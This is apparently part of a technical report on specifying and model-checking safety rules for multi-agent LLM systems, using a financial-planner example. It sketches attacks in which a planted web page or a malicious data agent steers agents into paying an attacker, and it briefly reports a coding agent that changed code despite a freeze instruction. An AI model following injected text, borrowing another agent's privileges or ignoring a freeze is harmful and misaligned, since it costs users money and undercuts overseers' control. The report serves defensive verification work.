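The formula for ASI03 covers an agent that borrows another's privileges. In the planner, the data agent is not allowed to make transfers, but it could ask the transaction agent to make one. If the transaction agent does so, the log contains `use(transaction, pay, data)`. This event breaks the rule because the data agent never received the privilege `pay`, even though the transaction agent is allowed to make payments.

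For this to work, the log must record which agent made the original request. If the data agent sends its request through the host agent and the log records only the host agent, the rule passes. Barke and Murali list a related rule that when a parent agent creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent's privileges must be a subset of the parent's. That check happens once, so a sub-agent could keep a privilege that its parent later loses. The formula in the table would catch this because it is evaluated at each use. It doesn't catch run D, where the data agent made no request and supplied a false account number.

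Misplaced trust has no formula because a log records what the user saw and clicked, but not what they believed. An analyst could add a proposition `misled` and use a language model to decide when it is true. Barke and Murali describe research that evaluates vague concepts this way, such as whether food is rotten. The formula would still be exact, but the verdict would be only as reliable as the model's judgement, and text that misled the user might also lead the model to a wrong answer.

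"Rogue" is a similar case, but the act behind the label may be easy to specify. Replit's coding agent, the example that Sotiropoulos and colleagues give for ASI10, reportedly ignored instructions not to change anything. If `freeze` records such an instruction and `unfreeze` its withdrawal, the rule is:

G(change → ¬(¬unfreeze S freeze))

The formula means that no change happens while a freeze is in force. A program could use it to find the breach, but not to work out why the agent went wrong.

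### Common errors

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues studied how people misunderstand LTL. Participants made far more errors when translating English into LTL than on the study's other kinds of question. The researchers consider this translation perhaps the most important task, since people can't use the logic without writing correct formulas. Some participants normally wrote LTL in Electrum, a modelling tool that can check what a formula means, but the researchers asked them to check only the syntax. The researchers acknowledge that the tool's other checks might have reduced the errors.

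A formula can pass every test because its trigger never occurs. Suppose the log records payments as `send_payment`, but the formula uses `transfer`. Then `transfer` is false everywhere, and G(transfer → O approve) holds on every run, including run B. To detect this, the analyst can also evaluate G ¬transfer on the test traces. If that formula holds on all of them, no trace has triggered the rule, so passing the tests is no evidence that payments were approved.

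Reversing an implication has a similar effect. One requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's test allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of the six models' attempts at it were correct. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula meaning that if neither condition holds, the system permits the override at the next step. When one of the conditions holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whatever happens to the override. The same mistake would turn "transfers are allowed only after approval" into G(approve → F transfer). This formula passes run B, where nobody approved anything, and fails a run in which the user approves a payment and then cancels it.

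The scope of a rule can also be too wide. Suppose the user approves a payment to the broker but drops the request before any money moves. A week later they make a new request, and the planner pays the broker without asking. If one log covers both requests, the old approval still counts, and the run passes the rule with matching payees. The analyst can limit the search to the time since the latest request:

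G(transfer(p) → Y((¬transfer(p) ∧ ¬request) S approve(p)))

Going back from the new transfer, we now meet the new request before we reach the old approval, so the run fails.

A formula's scope also includes the values it applies to, such as a particular travel route. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates company manuals into rules for agents. In its example, an agent must check a trip's distance before booking travel, and may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km. The rules track each route separately. If the formulas left out the route, a distance check for Toronto–Chicago would permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal, and one short trip would rule out flights on every route.

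An analyst can easily confuse "until" with "before" and write "the approval comes before the transfer" as approve U transfer. This formula requires an approval at every position before the transfer, so run A fails at its first event. A log that begins with an unapproved transfer passes, because there are no earlier positions to check.

Another confusion concerns what happens if the awaited event never comes. The formula x U y already requires y to happen, but Greenman and colleagues note that someone who writes (x U y) ∧ F y may believe otherwise. That person has in mind "weak until", written W, which also holds if y never happens and x stays true. Weak until is often the right operator for an agent. Anand and colleagues use it for the distance check:

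¬booking W distance_checked

This formula forbids bookings until the distance is checked, or for the whole run if it never is. It is equivalent to the precedence rule G(booking → O distance_checked).

### How well language models write specifications

Because few people can write such formulas, researchers have used language models to translate rules from English. Early results were poor. Dantas and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that leading models write syntactically correct formulas over 90% of the time, but that the formulas often have the wrong meaning. The survey's figures for meaning come from Planetarium, a benchmark for PDDL, a language for planning problems and not a temporal logic. Without examples, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases but correct PDDL in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

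*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found a similar gap between valid and correct formulas in LTL. Its translator wrote valid formulas 93.7% of the time but correct ones only 27.8% of the time, while older general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got at most 15.4% right. Automatic checks missed most of the errors, since 86.2% of all the translator's outputs passed as valid, satisfiable (some trace makes them true) and non-trivial.

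Newer models do much better, though the results depend heavily on the kind of formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English descriptions of 1,475 generated formulas of varying complexity. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68–69% of the descriptions correctly, and GPT-5.5 63–67%. Accuracy fell with formula size and nesting depth, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. When the descriptions concerned a robot moving between coloured regions instead of abstract placeholders, Opus 4.7 translated only 48% correctly.

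These figures need some caution because Bayat and colleagues reviewed only the descriptions that no model had translated correctly, so the review could only raise the scores. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) ran two current models once each on three sets of instructions.

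| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Commands for a mine rover, combining up to three patterns from a fixed catalogue | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Instructions for a robot that visits places and handles objects | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Sentences about five colours with nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% |

The rules in this section are short and mostly follow a catalogue, so the mine rover test is the closest match. Even at 97.2% accuracy, the formulas still need review, because a set of 25 rules would contain at least one wrong formula about half the time if errors are independent. None of these tests uses rules about an agent's tool calls.

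Newcomb and Ochoa's test is smaller but uses requirements from real software documents. Each of the six models translated 15 requirements five times. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% of its attempts correct. For 93% of the requirements, at least one of its five attempts was correct, but someone still has to recognise which one, and that takes some knowledge of temporal logic.

The most common error, found 32 times in the 450 formulas, was leaving out part of the requirement. Another 23 errors let a formula be true even when someone had broken the requirement. Under one requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Many formulas covered just one of these groups, and 27% of the attempts at this requirement were correct. Agents' permissions often also need to cover both those who may act and those who may not. A rule that lets the transaction agent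 make payments is of little use unless it also stops other agents from making them.

### Dialogues, decomposition and test traces

A clarification dialogue lets the user correct a misreading. Newcomb and Ochoa describe nl2spec, a tool that shows which part of the English produced each part of the formula, so the user can correct one part without rewriting the rest. Bayat and colleagues use fixed grammatical rules to turn the finished formula back into English, then ask the user to confirm it. Fixed rules are a good choice because a language model might describe what the user meant instead of what the formula requires.

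Asking about a specific run can be even clearer. "The user must approve every payment" could mean that any earlier approval is enough or that each approval covers only one payment. The answer to "If the user approves one payment and the agent sends it twice, is the second payment acceptable?" shows which reading is intended. But dialogue can resolve only the ambiguities that someone notices, and Dantas and colleagues report that semantic errors remain for novel or ambiguous requirements.

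Decomposition splits a long requirement into simpler ones and translates each separately. This reduces errors, but according to Dantas and colleagues no study has brought the semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. One difficulty is that the parts can be correct while their combination is too weak. Suppose a model splits the planner's rule into three:

- every transfer comes after an approval;
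- there are never more transfers than approvals;
- the user has approved every payee.

If the user approves a payment to X and then one to Y, but the planner pays X twice, the run satisfies all three. The second payment to X is still a breach because the user approved only one, and it violates the formula that requires matching payees.

A system can also restrict what the model can write. Schön and colleagues' own translator has the model answer fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether the robot must never enter some place, and builds the formula from the answers. With a model small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it reached 95.4% on the mine rover commands, but this version can't express rules outside its catalogue. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines a grammar that excludes invalid formulas with examples similar to the rule being translated. This raised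 the share of correct formulas from 31.4% to 67.1% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, a small model.

Anand and colleagues automate the test on traces. One language model translates the manual into formulas, while another writes sample traces and labels them as compliant or not. An ordinary program then checks the traces against the formulas and compares the results with the labels, and the models revise whatever disagrees. Anand and colleagues rightly treat agreement as evidence, not proof, because both models work from the same manual and could misinterpret a clause in the same way. A person should therefore write at least some of the forbidden traces, which doesn't require knowing temporal logic. For example, a person can recognise that a broker shouldn't receive the money twice without knowing how to write that rule as a formula.

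## A full specification of a host agent and its sub-tasks

Each rule so far covers a single risk. A specification for a whole system needs many rules, and they have to be compatible, because two sensible rules can conflict in the same run. Allegrini and colleagues published such a specification in October 2025, in the paper that the financial planner comes from. The current version has 16 properties for the host agent, down from 17 in the first version, and 14 for its sub-tasks.

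Nearly all the properties are in CTL, where A means "on every path" and E means "on at least one path". Some also use AX, which means "in every possible next state".

### The host agent's four components

The **core** receives the user's request. Its language model interprets the request, a dialogue manager asks the user about anything ambiguous, and a session manager stores the conversation's context and the user's credentials. The core uses the request and the session's current state to produce an "intent", a statement of what the user wants, such as "invest $1,000 at low risk" for the planner.

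The **registry** lists the outside agents, tools and services that the host agent can use. Each entry has a profile with the entity's skills and the technical details needed to call it. The language model uses the intent and the entries it finds to build a plan. Allegrini and colleagues call this plan a Task DAG (directed acyclic graph), a set of sub-tasks linked by arrows that show which must finish before others can start and never form a loop. The planner's Task DAG has three sub-tasks that run in order: gather market data, calculate the risk, and make the transfer.

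The **orchestrator** works through the plan in the order its arrows show and combines the results. The **communication layer** sends each sub-task to the chosen agent or tool using the right protocol, such as A2A or MCP, and returns the result.

An analyst who adopts this model for the planner has to update the inventory of privileges. The planner's transaction agent holds the bank credential, but here the session manager handles stored credentials, and it is in the same component as the model that reads the data agent's report.

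### The eleven states of a sub-task

The second model, the task lifecycle, follows a single sub-task from its creation to its end. The table shows what each state would mean for the $1,000 transfer.

| State | The transfer |
|---|---|
| CREATED | The host agent has put the transfer in its plan |
| AWAITING DEPENDENCY | The transfer is waiting for the risk calculation |
| READY | The risk calculation has finished |
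| DISPATCHING | The communication layer is sending the sub-task to the transaction agent |
| IN PROGRESS | The transaction agent is working on the payment |
| COMPLETED | The transaction agent has reported success |
| FAILED | An attempt went wrong, for example because the bank didn't answer |
| RETRY SCHEDULED | The host agent is going to try again |
| FALLBACK SELECTED | The host agent has chosen another way to make the payment |
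| ERROR | The host agent has given up |
| CANCELED | Someone has withdrawn the transfer |

In run A, where everything goes well, the transfer passes through the first six states in order. These states are the host agent's own records, not the bank's.

### The host agent's properties

The table gives the main properties by kind, with shorter names than in the original. D is the plan, and i is a sub-task in it.

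| Kind | Property | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | HP1: every request eventually gets a reply | AG(request → AF reply) |
| Liveness | HP2: the core eventually clarifies the intent behind every request | AG(request → AF intent) |
| Liveness | HP3: every intent eventually leads to a plan | AG(intent → AF plan) |
| Liveness | HP4: the host agent eventually invokes every sub-task in a plan | AG(plan → ∀i ∈ D: AF invoke(i)) |
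| Safety | HP9: the host agent invokes only entities that passed validation | AG(invoke(e) → validated(e)) |
| Safety | HP10: the host agent invokes a sub-task only when the ones it depends on are complete | AG(∀i ∈ D: invoke(i) → ∀p ∈ parents(i): completed(p)) |
| Safety | HP11: the host agent replies only after invoking every sub-task | AG(reply → ∀i ∈ D: invoked(i)) |
| Completeness | HP12: every request leads to a plan or to a clarification | AG(request → AF(plan ∨ clarify)) |
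| Fairness | HP13: every A2A call eventually gets a response | AG(a2a_call → AF a2a_response) |
| Reachability | HP15: a reply is always possible | EF reply |

HP5 and HP6 complete the liveness properties. Every sub-task that the host agent invokes must eventually produce a result, and once all the results are available, the orchestrator must eventually combine them. HP7 and HP8 are two more safety properties. HP7 limits the plan to entities found in the registry, and HP8 limits calls to sub-tasks in the plan. HP14 is the same as HP13, but for MCP.

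The expression ∀i ∈ D ("for every sub-task i in the plan") isn't part of CTL. For a known plan, it is shorthand for a list of formulas, one per sub-task. But the language model writes a new plan for each request, so checking these properties in advance requires choosing a specific plan or at least limiting the plan's size.

### The sub-task's properties

The lifecycle properties mostly say which changes of state are allowed. Each state name below is short for "the sub-task is in this state".

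| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| TL4: a sub-task that the host agent is dispatching eventually gets under way | AG(DISPATCHING → AF IN PROGRESS) |
| TL5: dispatch comes only after READY | G(DISPATCHING → previous = READY) |
| TL6: completion comes only after IN PROGRESS | G(COMPLETED → previous = IN PROGRESS) |
| TL7: ERROR is permanent | AG(ERROR → AG ERROR) |
| TL8: a retry comes only after a failure | AG(RETRY SCHEDULED → previous = FAILED) |
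| TL9: cancellation is permanent | AG(CANCELED → AG CANCELED) |
| TL10: no sub-task waits for a dependency forever | AG(AWAITING DEPENDENCY → AF ¬AWAITING DEPENDENCY) |
| TL11: a waiting sub-task eventually becomes ready once its dependencies are satisfied | AG((AWAITING DEPENDENCY ∧ satisfied) → AF READY) |
| TL14: a scheduled retry goes to dispatch if the retry policy permits | AG((RETRY SCHEDULED ∧ retry_permitted) → AX DISPATCHING) |

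TL12 and TL13 describe what can follow a failure. The sub-task must go to RETRY SCHEDULED or ERROR, or to FALLBACK SELECTED if there is a fallback.

Some of the notation needs correcting before a program could check the specification. TL5 and TL6 have G where CTL requires AG. "Previous" also has to be defined as the last *different* state. If it meant the state one step earlier, a sub-task that stayed in COMPLETED for two steps would break TL6, because its previous state at the second step would be COMPLETED.

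Allegrini and colleagues list TL10 under safety, but it is a liveness property, so a monitor could enforce it only with a deadline.

### Four control points

In a case study in the paper's first version, Allegrini and colleagues use four control points, one for each component, to connect the properties to attacks.

| Control point | Threat | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Core: intent integrity | Prompt injection and jailbreaks that change what the agent is trying to do | HP2, HP12 |
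| Registry: trust anchoring | Malicious agents and tools | HP9 |
| Orchestrator: delegation monitoring | Sub-tasks that start too early, and failures that spread | HP10 |
| Communication layer: zero trust | Messages that are forged, altered or read by outsiders | HP13, HP14 |

This is a good way to organise defences because it assigns responsibility for stopping each threat at a specific place. But the properties themselves are often too weak to rule out the threats they are meant to address.

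#### The core

HP2 guarantees that the core settles on some intent, and HP12 guarantees that it doesn't silently drop a request. Neither requires the intent to match what the user wanted. Suppose the planner saved an attacker's account number during an earlier session, and the core now interprets "invest $1,000" as "send $1,000 to that account". Both properties still hold, because an intent exists and a plan follows.

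HP12 is also redundant. If every request leads to an intent (HP2) and every intent leads to a plan (HP3), then every request leads to a plan. The first version of HP12 used EX instead of AF, so it required only that one possible next step lead to a plan or a clarification.

One repair is to show the user the intent before planning starts and record the answer:

AG(plan → intent_confirmed)

Here `intent_confirmed` is true only if the user has confirmed the intent behind this particular plan. Ordinary code should record this confirmation, for the same reason that the language model shouldn't record approvals. The repair adds a question for the user and can fail in the same way as run E, where the user approved the attacker's account.

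*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) takes requirements from the user's prompt, which its threat model treats as trusted. A translation step expresses the prompt in a fixed vocabulary, such as "this action is required", and an ordinary program rejects any requirement that is malformed or names an invalid tool. The rest become CTL formulas that the agent's plan must satisfy before it runs. For the planner, "invest $1,000" could produce a requirement for a transfer of exactly that amount. A planted web page couldn't influence this requirement, because no agent has read the page yet. But the user never named a payee, so the planner can't determine the right account from the prompt.

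#### The registry

HP9 is only as good as the validation process it refers to. If validation consists of checking that an Agent Card is complete and properly signed, the attacker's data agent will pass, because the attacker can publish and sign a card full of false claims. An agent can also behave well during validation and badly afterwards. No formula can show that `validated` is true of the right agents. The operator can make the claim narrower, though, by recording which version of an agent passed, for which tasks and until when:

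AG(invoke(e, v, t) → validated(e, v, t))

The host agent may give task t to version v of agent e only while a validation for that combination is in force, so a data agent validated only for market news could not receive a payment task.

Even perfect validation would not prevent runs B to E, in which the operator's own transaction agent makes the harmful transfer. HP9 concerns who receives a sub-task and ignores what is in it. Nikolaou and colleagues instead label each value in a plan by its source. Text that the plan itself contains is trusted, while the output of an outside tool is not, and a value computed from several others takes the least trusted label among them. One of their rules is:

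AG(call_send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"Tainted" means the value came from an untrusted source. If the account number came from a web page, this rule would stop runs B, D and E, but also run A. To allow run A, the operator would have to configure the labels so that a match in the trusted directory of brokers clears the taint. Run C would then pass, because the rule doesn't count payments.

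#### The orchestrator

HP10 requires the risk calculation to come before the investment, as Allegrini and colleagues want. It could also enforce approval. If the plan includes a sub-task "get the user's approval", with an arrow from it to the transfer, HP10 rules out run B.

But the language model writes the plan. If it follows a planted instruction, it may leave out the approval or the arrow, and HP10 will hold on the shorter plan. An ordinary program should therefore check every plan that contains a transfer:

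AG(plan → ∀i ∈ D: is_transfer(i) → ∃p ∈ parents(i): is_approval(p))

In words, every transfer must depend directly on an approval. To stop run D, the planner would still need the rule about matching payees. Allegrini and colleagues designed their framework to be domain-independent, so it has no events for approvals or payees. An operator should use it as a base and add rules for whatever the agents can spend, delete or disclose.

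#### The communication layer

"Zero trust" here means that the host agent verifies every message, whoever appears to have sent it. Allegrini and colleagues require verifiable identity, message integrity and confidentiality. HP13 and HP14 express none of these. They require only that a response arrives, so a forged response would satisfy them. A safety property such as AG(accept(m) → authentic(m)), where a cryptographic check determines whether message m is authentic, is closer to what Allegrini and colleagues describe.

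HP13 also requires something that the host agent can't ensure. The attacker's data agent can accept a task and never reply. In model checking, a fairness condition is normally an assumption about the surroundings, for example that a network which keeps trying will eventually deliver a message. That is a reasonable assumption about a network and a bad one about an attacker. The formula also doesn't match responses to calls, so one response could satisfy it for ten calls. Both problems disappear if each call has a number c and the host agent stops waiting after a set time:

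AG(a2a_call(c) → AF(a2a_response(c) ∨ timeout(c)))

HP2 needs a similar exception, because a user who walks away will never answer the dialogue manager's question.

### A failed sub-task blocks the reply

Allegrini and colleagues define the properties but report no model-checking run. They leave deriving a model from an agent's code and checking the properties on it to future work. An analyst can still test the properties by hand, by choosing an ordinary failure and working out what each property requires in that case.

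Suppose the planning agent has crashed and there is no substitute:

1. The risk calculation fails repeatedly and ends in ERROR. By TL7, it stays there.
2. The transfer depends on the risk calculation, which will never be complete, so HP10 never allows the host agent to invoke the transfer.
3. HP4 requires the host agent to invoke every sub-task in the plan, so this run breaks HP4.
4. HP11 allows a reply only after the host agent has invoked every sub-task. The host agent therefore can't tell the user that the investment failed.
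5. HP1 requires a reply. The host agent has to break either HP1 or HP11.

A host agent that strictly followed HP10 and HP11 would deadlock here, even though Allegrini and colleagues present their properties as a way to prevent deadlocks. The user would never receive the message saying that nothing had happened to their money.

Rebuilding the plan resolves the conflict if the host agent finds another planning agent. The host agent can then add a new risk calculation, make the same transfer depend on it instead, and invoke the transfer. If it can't find another planning agent, the only sensible new plan leaves out the transfer. HP11 then allows a reply, provided that D means the current plan. HP4 still fails, because the obligation to invoke the transfer arose under the old plan.

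The specification needs a way to abandon a sub-task. TL10 already requires the transfer to leave AWAITING DEPENDENCY, without saying where it should go. Three changes would settle this:

- AG((awaiting(i) ∧ lost_parent(i)) → AF canceled(i))
- HP4: AG(plan → ∀i ∈ D: AF(invoke(i) ∨ canceled(i)))
- HP11: AG(reply → ∀i ∈ D: ended(i))

Here `lost_parent(i)` means that a sub-task on which i depends is in ERROR or CANCELED, and `ended(i)` means that i is in COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED. In the example, once the host agent cancels the transfer, every sub-task has ended and the user gets a reply. In a longer plan, the cancellation would pass along the arrows to everything that depends on the failed step. HP1 also requires every sub-task to end eventually, which is why the time limits on calls matter.

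The new HP11 also prevents the host agent from replying too early. The original requires the agent only to have *invoked* each sub-task, so it could reply "your money is invested" while the transfer was still in progress. To also ensure that a success message is accurate, the analyst can add AG(reply_success → ∀i ∈ D: completed(i)).

In either form, `reply` has to mean the final answer. The host agent must ask the user to approve the payee before it invokes the transfer. If that question counted as a reply, HP11 would forbid it, and the planner could never make an approved payment.

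A model checker would find the deadlock quickly, but only if the model allows sub-tasks to fail. If the analyst assumes every sub-task succeeds, the original properties hold and the checker does not detect the conflict. Dantas and colleagues warn more generally that verification of an agent's plan may rely on an inaccurate formal model.

### Failed dispatches and repeated payments

TL4 requires every sub-task in DISPATCHING to reach IN PROGRESS eventually. If the transaction agent is offline for a minute, the first attempt fails, a retry succeeds, and TL4 holds. If the agent never comes back, the sub-task ends in ERROR and TL4 is false. A user who cancels during dispatch also makes TL4 false, because TL9 keeps the sub-task in CANCELED. The repair is to allow these outcomes:

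AG(DISPATCHING → AF(IN PROGRESS ∨ FAILED ∨ CANCELED))

TL5 and TL14 contradict each other more directly. TL14 sends a permitted retry straight from RETRY SCHEDULED to DISPATCHING, but TL5 allows DISPATCHING only after READY, so both can hold only if the system never permits a retry. The analyst could add RETRY SCHEDULED to the states that TL5 allows before DISPATCHING, but it seems better to send retries back through READY so that the host agent can check in one place, before every attempt, that the user's approval still stands.

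TL14 has a further problem with AX, which requires the change at the very next step. That works in a model of one sub-task. In a model of the whole planner, the next step might belong to another sub-task, and TL14 would fail although nothing had gone wrong. The "until" operator avoids this:

AG((RETRY SCHEDULED ∧ retry_permitted) → A[RETRY SCHEDULED U (READY ∨ CANCELED)])

On every path, the sub-task now stays in RETRY SCHEDULED until it becomes ready or someone cancels it. TL12 and TL13 also use AX and need the same change.

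The most expensive gap for the planner is in TL8, which allows a retry after any failure. If the bank's confirmation is lost, the host agent records FAILED and sends the transfer again. TL8 holds, but the broker receives the money twice, as in run C. FALLBACK SELECTED has the same risk, since a second transaction agent cannot detect that the first one succeeded.

The retry policy is the natural place for a safeguard. If `unknown` is true when the host agent can't tell whether the bank paid, the rule for transfers is:

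AG((RETRY SCHEDULED ∧ unknown) → ¬retry_permitted)

The host agent would have to ask the bank about the first payment before retrying, and it should do the same before using a fallback. Alternatively, every attempt could carry the same approval number, so that the bank rejects duplicates. The safety properties also make ERROR and CANCELED permanent but not COMPLETED, so a finished transfer could return to READY and be sent again without violating any of them. Adding AG(COMPLETED → AG COMPLETED) prevents this.

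### "Always possible" and EF

Allegrini and colleagues say HP15 requires that it is always possible to reach a state in which the host agent replies, but its formula is EF reply. CTL evaluates a formula at the start of the model, so EF reply requires only that at least one run from the start contains a reply. The planner that deadlocks when the planning agent crashes satisfies the formula, because the planning agent works in another run.

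The formula for "always possible" is AG EF reply. The deadlocked planner violates this formula because no path from the deadlock leads to a reply. HP15 would therefore have exposed the conflict between HP10 and HP11 if it had included AG.

AG EF reply can be too strict for a system that handles one request and stops. After the final answer there are no more replies, so the formula fails even if the planner did everything right. In that case, the analyst can define `waiting` as true from a request until its reply and write:

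AG(waiting → EF reply)

HP1 is stronger than this formula because it requires the reply on every path. The weaker formula is still worth checking separately. If an outside agent may never respond and the host agent has no time limit, HP1 fails on the run where the host agent waits forever. Checking AG(waiting → EF reply) then shows whether the host agent could still reply if the response came, or has no way left to reply.

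## Checking workflows and protocols before deployment

An analyst who tests a specification by hand finds failures only in the cases they think to try. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and a rule, then searches all the runs the description allows, looking for one that breaks the rule. It doesn't need live agents, so an analyst can use it before the planner is built.

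### States, transitions and counterexamples

The description, or model, consists of states and transitions. A state gives the value of everything the analyst chooses to track, and a transition is a step from one state to another. The table models the planner's $1,000 payment in a design that retries once after a failure.

| State | Approved | Payments made | Host agent's record | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
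| 1 | No | 0 | Not sent | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | Not sent | 3, 4 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | Completed | None |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | Failed | 5, 6 |
| 5 | Yes | 2 | Completed | None |
| 6 | Yes | 2 | Failed | None |

In state 2, the host agent sends the transfer and the bank pays. The confirmation then either arrives (state 3) or gets lost (state 4). After a lost confirmation, the host agent tries again and the bank pays a second time.

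Suppose the rule is that the bank never pays more than once. The checker tests the rule in state 1 and puts the next states in a queue. It takes each state from the queue in turn and does the same, skipping any it has already visited. States 1 to 4 satisfy the rule, but state 5 breaks it. The checker has stored how it reached each state, so it can print the path 1, 2, 4, 5. This path, called a counterexample, shows the same fault as run C, where the broker received the money twice on one approval. Because the checker works through the queue in order, no shorter path breaks the rule.

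If the host agent instead asks the bank about the first payment before retrying, state 4 leads to state 3. The checker then visits four states, finds no breach and stops.

Checking a liveness property requires a different search, because no finite run can show that the awaited event will never happen. The checker looks for a loop that the system could repeat forever without that event, such as a cycle of failed retries in which the user never gets a reply.

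The formal model allows a confirmation to be lost but assigns no probability to it. An analyst can handle a language model's choices in the same way. *AgentVerify* (2026), a proposed framework for verifying agents, treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a fixed machine. The checker explores every choice the machine permits, so nobody has to predict which one the language model will make.

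### How quickly models grow

The payment model tracks three things, with two, three and three possible values, which makes 18 combinations. The system can reach only six of them. The number of combinations grows very fast as a model tracks more things, a problem known as state explosion. In the host agent's task lifecycle, a sub-task can be in any of eleven states. Five sub-tasks have at most 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations, and ten have at most 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion. Storing all 26 billion at five bytes each would take about 130 gigabytes. Each additional yes-or-no fact, such as whether the user has approved a payment, can double the total.

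These are upper limits, and the actual number of combinations depends heavily on the order of the sub-tasks. If ten sub-tasks run one after another, with the earlier ones complete and the later ones waiting, there are at most 110 combinations. The 26 billion limit is relevant when sub-tasks run in parallel.

Analysts can make the model smaller by tracking less detail. *AgentVerify* maps each event in an agent's run to one of about 120 states, based on the kind of operation and the resource it uses. Tracking too much detail makes the number of states grow out of control, but a model with too little can't express the rule. If the model left out payees, for example, the check would miss run D, where the user approved the broker but the attacker received the money.

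Analysts can also limit the length of the search. In bounded model checking, which Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, describe, the checker looks for a counterexample with k steps. It writes the search as one large formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬φ(s₀, …, sₖ)

The formula is true when s₀ is a starting state, each state can follow from the one before, and the path breaks the rule φ. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that make the formula true, and any solution is a counterexample. The payment model has no solution with k = 2, but k = 3 gives the double payment, so a check that stopped at two steps would have missed it.

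### What a clean result means

If a search finds no breach, then none exists in the model being checked, within the search bound and under the assumed attacker. The repaired payment design passes, but a loss could still occur through something the model omits, beyond the bound, or under a different attacker.

The model assumes the bank answers correctly. If the bank replied "no payment found" while the first payment was still being processed, the host agent would retry and the broker would again receive the money twice. The checker can't find this run because the model has no state for a payment in progress.

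The model allows only one retry, so checking it cannot reveal a fault that first appears on a third attempt. It also has no attacker. Adding the planted web page would require the model to track payees. Even then, run E would satisfy a rule that requires only a matching approval, because the user approved the attacker's account.

A model can also pass because nothing happens in it, just as a formula can pass because its trigger never occurs. If the analyst forgot the step from state 1 to state 2, no money would ever move. Checking `EF completed`, which holds only if the model can reach a successful payment, would reveal the mistake.

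### Extracting a model from a workflow

Developers rarely use model checkers, partly because someone has to write the model. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an eight-step email agent, whose model takes about 60 lines in the input language of SPIN, a widely used checker. The paper's tool, also called Agentproof, extracts the model automatically from agents built with the toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. These toolkits already represent an agent's work as a graph or in a form that the tool can convert into one. The graph's nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and its arrows show which step can follow which.

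Agentproof then runs six checks on the graph:

- the start leads to every exit;
- every step that the agent can reach leads to some exit;
- no step other than an exit is a dead end;
- every arrow out of a routing step has a condition;
- the workflow includes a human review, if the operator requires one;
- every tool step names its tools.

The second check, written AG EF exit in CTL, is that the workflow can still finish from every state it can reach. When a check fails, the tool usually prints a path to the fault. In the email agent, the developer forgot to add a link from the step that drafts replies to ordinary messages to the step that sends them. Agentproof prints the path from the start to the draft, where the agent gets stuck. A test would reveal this fault only if it included an ordinary message.

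To check rules about order, Agentproof compiles a formula into an automaton and searches the workflow graph and the automaton together. Each combined state pairs a workflow step with an automaton state, which records what has happened so far. The number of combined states is at most the number of steps times the number of automaton states, and the largest search in the tests visited 24. Xavier and colleagues also generated ten random runs of each workflow. For two common kinds of rule, the graph search found every violation that appeared in these runs and one that did not.

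#### Results on 18 workflows

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows as a test set. Five (27%) had structural defects, including a brainstorming agent that looped forever. Ten (55%) failed the human-approval rule. They deliberately included typical faults, so these figures show what the tool can detect, not how common the faults are in practice. They also acknowledge that some of the ten may not need human review because the task carries little risk.

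The tool's structural checks are fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs with 5,000 steps. The workflows in the test set had only 5 to 12 steps.

The human-approval rule only requires a human review somewhere in the workflow, so the planner would pass even if some path to the transfer skipped the approval. A much better, optional version of the check removes all the human steps from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. If it can, there is a path to that tool that no person reviews.

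A formula can also permit the behaviour it was written to prevent. One of the sample policies, meant to require approval for software deployments, is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. In Agentproof's notation, this means that an approval must follow each deployment before the next deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards satisfies it. Applied to the planner's transfers, the same form would catch the repeated payment in run C but pass a run that pays first and gets approval later. *AgentVerify* has a similar template that requires a person to confirm a critical action within the next k steps, which may be too late for a bank transfer.

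#### Limits of the graph

Agentproof's results depend on the graph it extracts. In LangGraph, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would treat a step called `manager_signoff` as a model call and raise a false alarm. A step called `human_review` that only runs another language model would presumably pass.

The tool also treats every conditional arrow as one the agent can follow, although some conditions may never hold. This can produce false alarms, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how many. The checks would also miss run D, because the graph contains no payees or amounts.

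#### Evidence for AgentVerify

*AgentVerify* provides 23 templates for LTL rules about memory, tools, MCP and human interaction. Its main result is 86.67% accuracy on 15 artificial scenarios, compared with 80% for a simpler method that checks contracts and 46.67% for a monitor without temporal logic. If each scenario counts once, the difference between 86.67% and 80% is a single scenario. The test applied the rules to recorded runs, so it provides little evidence of how well the framework would check a design before deployment. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Dantas and colleagues rate it at high risk of bias.

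### Plans that don't exist yet

Agentproof can check a workflow that a developer wrote in advance. In the planner, the language model writes a plan only after the request arrives, so at deployment there is no plan to check. Dantas and colleagues found that 15 of the 38 studies they reviewed check before execution, and most of these need a finite workflow fixed in advance.

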